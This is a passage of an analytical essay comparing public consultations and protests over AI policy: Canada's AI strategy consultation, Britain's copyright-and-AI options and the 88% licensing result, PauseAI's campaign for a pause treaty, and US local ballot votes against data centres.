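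The strategy largely leaves out the more distinctive demands. It contains no new tax on companies that profit from AI, and instead directs businesses to existing tax incentives. It also doesn't require the human rights assessments that the Muslim lawyers wanted. The government promises in it to speed up the use of AI with law enforcement and security agencies for purposes such as preventing fraud. Artists had asked for consent and compensation, but the government offered a $50 million programme to help them use AI "on their own terms".

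The government had not reopened the question of whether to promote AI. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy acknowledges that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity, but calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on wider use. This is close to the deficit model that Wynne criticised. The strategy also promises Canadians a "meaningful voice" in debates about AI, but none of its listed actions gives the general public a regular way to be heard.

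### Britain's four options

The British consultation was narrower. Developers train AI models on enormous numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles, many of them under copyright, and the government wanted to decide when they should need permission. It asked for views between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the four options it offered:

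- Option 0: leave the law as it was.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright and require licensing in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad data mining exception, allowing developers to copy works for training without permission.
- Option 3: create a data mining exception with an opt-out, so developers could copy works unless the right holder objected, and require more transparency from developers.

The government preferred option 3, which it presented as a compromise. Many creative workers thought it put the burden on the wrong people, because a photographer or songwriter would have to find a way to object to every use of work that might already be all over the internet. Many respondents said this would be impractical.

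Of the 11,520 responses, 10,110 came through the online form and the rest by email. Over 3,000 used or adapted templates that campaigning organisations and individuals had circulated. Officials read every response. Among the online responses, 88% supported licensing in all cases and 3% supported the government's preferred option.

The template responses, which took less effort to send than original ones, didn't decide the result. Even if all of the roughly 3,000 had come through the online form and supported option 1, about 83% of the remaining form responses would still have favoured it. A larger problem is that people chose whether to respond, and most responses reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries. The 88% reflects how strongly those people objected, but it isn't an estimate of what the British public thought.

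### The campaign outside the consultation

Creative workers also campaigned outside the consultation. On the day it closed, newspapers across the country carried the slogan "Make It Fair" on their front pages. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its twelve track titles, read in order, form a demand that the government not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies.

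Campaigners also tried to change the Data (Use and Access) Bill as it went through Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amendments on AI and copyright. The most persistent demand was that developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement several times, once by 272 to 125, and each time the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove it. In May 2025 more than 400 artists and others, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, wrote to the prime minister in support of the requirement.

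The bill became law in June without the disclosure rule, but ministers had accepted a duty to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. The Act required the report to cover transparency, licensing and enforcement, among other topics.

In its report of 18 March 2026, the UK government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, but it did not adopt licensing in all cases. It found "no consensus" on how to protect creators while giving developers access to good material, and said it would not change the law until it was confident that reform would work. It proposed to develop best practice on transparency with industry and experts instead of passing a disclosure law, though that work might inform later legislation.

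British officials reported "no consensus" even though 88% of respondents had backed the same option. The description is odd, but a consultation isn't a vote, and developers and creators really did disagree. The finding let ministers drop an unpopular policy without adopting the popular one. Canadian officials had reported a consensus that critics found too convenient, and that finding also left ministers with plenty of freedom to decide.

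Since 1988, British law has protected some computer-generated works that have no human author. On this smaller matter, the government did propose what most people who answered the question wanted, which was to end the protection for works made solely by AI.

### The responses or Parliament?

The responses and the parliamentary campaign overlapped so much in timing and people that nobody can completely separate their effects. The report attributes the change of preference to "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence, and developments in AI and in other countries, and it attributes its own existence to the debate on the bill. On this account, the responses helped to discredit option 3, and Parliament forced the government to give an answer by a fixed date.

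That seems plausible, because ministers could have ignored the responses for years without the Act, and could more easily have said that the Lords were speaking for a few celebrities if there had been no responses. But option 3 also had little support among those it was supposed to help. Some AI developers and researchers said it would be more restrictive than the rules in competing countries, so the government had less to lose by abandoning it than if the dispute had simply been between artists and technology companies.

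### Creators as an economic interest

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that this was an industry protecting its income, and that calling it public participation flatters it. Newspaper publishers defended their copyrights on their own front pages, which few groups of citizens could do. Less organised groups, such as researchers and small firms, might have to pay for data under licensing. Creators don't all have the same interests either, and some respondents feared that large organisations would get most of the licensing money and individual artists very little.

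But a financial interest doesn't disqualify anyone. The developers who wanted an exception had one too, as did some people on both sides at Maki. In Wynne's terms, which the British report doesn't use, creators were well qualified to say whether a promised benefit was plausible and who would pay for it. Their interest affects how much weight the government should give their numbers. The 88% of online responses weren't a mandate from the country, but ignoring evidence that an opt-out wouldn't work for the people expected to use it would also have been a mistake.

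### What each campaign changed

The British campaign stopped a policy, at least for now. It did not win compulsory licensing or a disclosure law, and developers can still train models in countries with looser rules. It succeeded partly because the government had offered a short list of options, including the one the campaigners wanted. Opposition could therefore be reported as a percentage, which ministers had to explain. Canada's open-ended questions gave people more freedom to object, but their objections were summarised as themes, without numbers.

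The list also limited what the British campaign could achieve. All four options were about permission and payment for training, so none would have addressed the serious grievance of an illustrator who loses work to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures. The Canadian groups wanted to discuss that kind of problem, and no option on an official list would have satisfied them.

Their refusal is harder to link to results. The ministry kept the October deadline and the survey. The one visible change to the Task Force followed a separate letter from Black scholars, who had noticed that it had no Black members. Scassa reports that the government then added a Black law student. The Canadian groups also had fewer ways to apply pressure, because the earlier AI bill had died and they had no equivalent of the British data bill to amend. By staying out, they may have made the official record look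 more favourable to AI, although the ministry also received close to 300 supplementary papers and letters, some from non-governmental organisations.

The next federal consultation, on AI transparency, ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026, twice as long as the sprint, though there is no evidence that the boycott was the reason. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five topics, again chosen by the government. This time OpenMedia (2026) took part.

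On 2 October the government named a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two people from the 2025 Task Force, the investor Patrick Pichette and the economist Ajay Agrawal (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*). Later that month, in a new open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, AI by All complained that the council had no clearly designated civil society representation. It asked for a permanent role for civil society and Indigenous peoples, so that they would no longer be consulted only after the main decisions had taken shape.

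## PauseAI and local opposition to data centres

The Canadian and British campaigners were responding to government plans. PauseAI, an international protest group, asks whether companies should build more powerful AI at all, a question governments have mostly not asked. Residents who oppose data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, are asking a smaller question about their own towns, and many of them were able to vote on it in November 2026.

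### What PauseAI wants

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold because he feared AI could destroy humanity. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Meindertsma had earlier co-founded an online platform to involve people in decision-making, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

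PauseAI became a registered foundation in February 2024 and lists donations, grants and merchandise as its sources of income. It has national chapters in countries including Germany and Kenya, though PauseAI US operates independently. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller (2026), who directs the British chapter, put its costs at about £100,000 a year and said it had no funding beyond June.

PauseAI's main demand is a treaty that pauses the development of advanced AI worldwide. An international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. Miller thinks governments could enforce this because the supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated.

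Miller describes an "absolute commitment to non-violence" and a measured tone, meant to appeal to people who have never joined a campaign. Other activists are more confrontational. Members of a separate group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and one campaigner went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. In *March Against the Machines*, Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group that has joined the London protests, tells supporters to look for groups organising "nonviolent direct action".

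### From twenty protesters to a thousand

In February 2025, about 20 PauseAI members met in Parliament Square in London to demand a pause treaty from the leaders gathering at an AI summit in Paris. "Governments are racing ahead with no consent from society," Miller said, according to Jones's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*.

On 28 February 2026, over 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) said it wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. About half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with harm from existing AI products. Miller's account of the year, written three months later, lists plenty of press coverage of the march but no new promise from a chief executive.

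An open letter may have achieved more. In August 2025 the British chapter accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, in a letter signed by 63 politicians. The company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. This is the closest thing to a concession on PauseAI's record, but the order of events is the only evidence that the letter caused it. The chapter was also asking for much less than a pause. It wanted the company to keep a promise about how it would release new models, which assumed that the company would release them.

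Protests became more frequent in autumn 2026, and PauseAI was only one of the groups involved. Torrez counted about two dozen people at a September rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). A national walkout on 20 October had a much broader list of backers, including a nurses' union and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). One of its rallies was outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). Mills reported that PauseAI then drew around 1,000 people on 21 November to what the group called its largest rally (*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026).

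Miller claims that attendance at the British protests has doubled roughly every seven months. A reader who replied to the post was doubtful, because turnout had been flat between late 2023 and May 2024 and because the February 2026 figure included Pull the Plug's supporters. Only about 150 people had come with PauseAI. The November rally supports Miller's claim, if the figure of 1,000 is right and the crowds are comparable, because the trend predicts a little over 700 by then, starting from 300 in February. But the rally is only one data point, and 1,000 people is a modest crowd for a group that believes everyone's life is at stake. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) profiles a German organiser who gave up a doctorate to campaign, and its headline is about why worry over AI brings so few people onto the streets.

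### Whether any government had asked

The official exercises in Belgium, Canada and Britain all took the development of AI for granted and left out PauseAI's question of whether to pause it. In February 2026, PauseAI complained that the British government had produced no new law on the safety of advanced AI, "not even a consultation".

Someone who wanted a pause could have said so to the Belgian panel or in the Canadian survey. But the organisers had not set out to learn whether people wanted one, and nobody in government had to treat such a request as an answer. Wynne's account fits these cases well.

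On 8 September 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament to prohibit anyone from developing or operating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

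Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in the United States. Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

PauseAI can't claim much credit for either bill. ControlAI, a separate campaign group, published the British letter, and several employees of AI companies supported the American bill. Their warnings probably carry more weight with legislators than a march does. But the bills show that a legislature can consider "don't build it" as an answer, so leaving it out of the consultations was a choice.

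### One side of an argument among experts

According to Wynne, people who participate uninvited usually dispute how experts have defined an issue. PauseAI more often cites experts to support its case. An early article by Barten and Meindertsma opened by citing the hundreds of scientists and business leaders who had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The press release for the February march quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10 and 50 per cent. In September 2026, protesters went to Downing Street days after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said his personal estimate of the chance was more than 10 per cent within a decade.

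Other experts disagree. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described experts as split over how likely such a catastrophe is and when it might come. There is a good case that PauseAI has joined a dispute among specialists instead of challenging how they define the issue. A critic could go further and accuse it of the category mistake Wynne describes, treating a political decision as though a scientist's probability estimate could settle it.

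I don't think the charge quite sticks, a reader of Wynne might answer, because of who else accepts the warnings.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that AI poses a severe risk to humanity, and their companies are still building it. They and PauseAI differ less about the size of the danger than about whether a company may impose it on everyone else, which was the subject of Miller's complaint about "no consent from society". No estimate of the danger can settle that disagreement. Whether a 10% risk is too high, and who has to agree to it, are the kind of questions Wynne thinks ordinary citizens are qualified to help answer.

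PauseAI's proposed treaty is harder to defend on these grounds. An agency would decide when it was safe to resume, which makes ending the pause a largely technical matter. Governments could still use the veto for political reasons, if they expected their countries to miss out on the benefits or feared that an authoritarian state would use AI to oppress its people, but the public would have no direct part in it.

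Pull the Plug is closer to Wynne's description. Its *Let People Control AI* lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage, and objects to governments and technology companies making the decisions alone. The group's supporters don't need to believe any forecast about superintelligence. The two groups could march together because they agreed on slowing AI down, though not on the reasons. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the February crowd, "We do not agree on everything," according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*.

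### Writing speeches for MPs

PauseAI also works through official channels. Its British chapter proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety that was held in December 2025, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. The chapter has also submitted written evidence to the committee examining a cyber security bill. PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament in Brussels.

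Some of this is invited participation in the ordinary sense, and, as Wynne would expect, the committee's topic limited what PauseAI proposed. The committee was considering cyber security, so PauseAI suggested an amendment creating a way to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. The amendment may be sensible, but it doesn't address whether to build more powerful AI. Miller argues that modest proposals like this earn credibility with politicians, and that a group called PauseAI can't easily drop its main demand. The second claim seems right so far, since the rallies have continued to call for a moratorium.

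The effect of the lobbying is less clear. The reader who questioned the attendance figures also asked how many MPs had used the drafted speeches, and recalled hearing that only one or two MPs had come to a film screening the chapter held in Parliament.

Miller's ambitions are much larger. In one scenario for success, PauseAI UK becomes a "special interest group" modelled on the American sugar lobby, with 10,000 dedicated volunteers who contact politicians whenever they deal with AI policy. In the other, an AI disaster frightens the public and a million people march on Westminster.

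### Data centres on the ballot

Residents who oppose data centres cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Their case is simpler to make because it doesn't require a view on superintelligence.

Local opponents can also take their objections to the ballot. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

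A data centre needs a site, and local authorities usually control what companies may build there. In many states, residents who collect enough signatures can put a local ordinance to a vote, so a campaign that begins with neighbours complaining can end with a decision that binds the council. The residents of Maki took a similar path, but their referendum was only advisory. PauseAI has no equivalent option because it seeks a worldwide treaty, which no electorate can vote on.

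A binding local vote on a data centre decides only whether it can be built there. If a town refuses, the company may build in the next county and train the same model there. People may also vote against a data centre and use a chatbot every day without contradicting themselves. The results are strong evidence that voters didn't want these buildings near them on the terms offered, but much weaker evidence about what they think of AI. Campaigners in London have tried to link the two issues. On 5 December 2026, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people to Downing Street to demand controls on both AI and the growth of data centres, Mills reported.

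### Who gave the protesters a mandate?

PauseAI's supporters are self-selected, and the pause they want would bind billions of people, including some who would gladly accept more risk in return for faster medical research. Some opponents also doubt that the anger is real. Eastman (2026) made that charge about protests in the United States and Poland in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. The charge would be implausible against PauseAI UK, which has £100,000 a year, too little to pay for much of a campaign to create panic.

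The usual reply is that protesters put a question on the agenda and leave others to decide it. PauseAI can fairly say this about its proposed treaty, which would have no force until governments signed it. It can also point out that nobody elected the AI companies, whose decisions affect just as many people. Wynne made the same point about innovation in general. Being unelected weakens the companies' standing to complain, but it doesn't give the protesters a mandate.

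The reply works less well for the sugar lobby, which is a poor example of democratic agenda-setting. An organised minority that lobbies every MP heavily is trying to get its way whether or not most voters agree. If PauseAI became that powerful, it would need better evidence of public support than the size of its mailing list.

Pull the Plug has looked for such evidence in a citizens' assembly. After the December march, it planned a public meeting to discuss the "democratic people's mandate" from what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. An assembly chosen by lottery can represent the public better than a march, but its members, unlike the American voters in their own towns, have no authority to commit everyone else.
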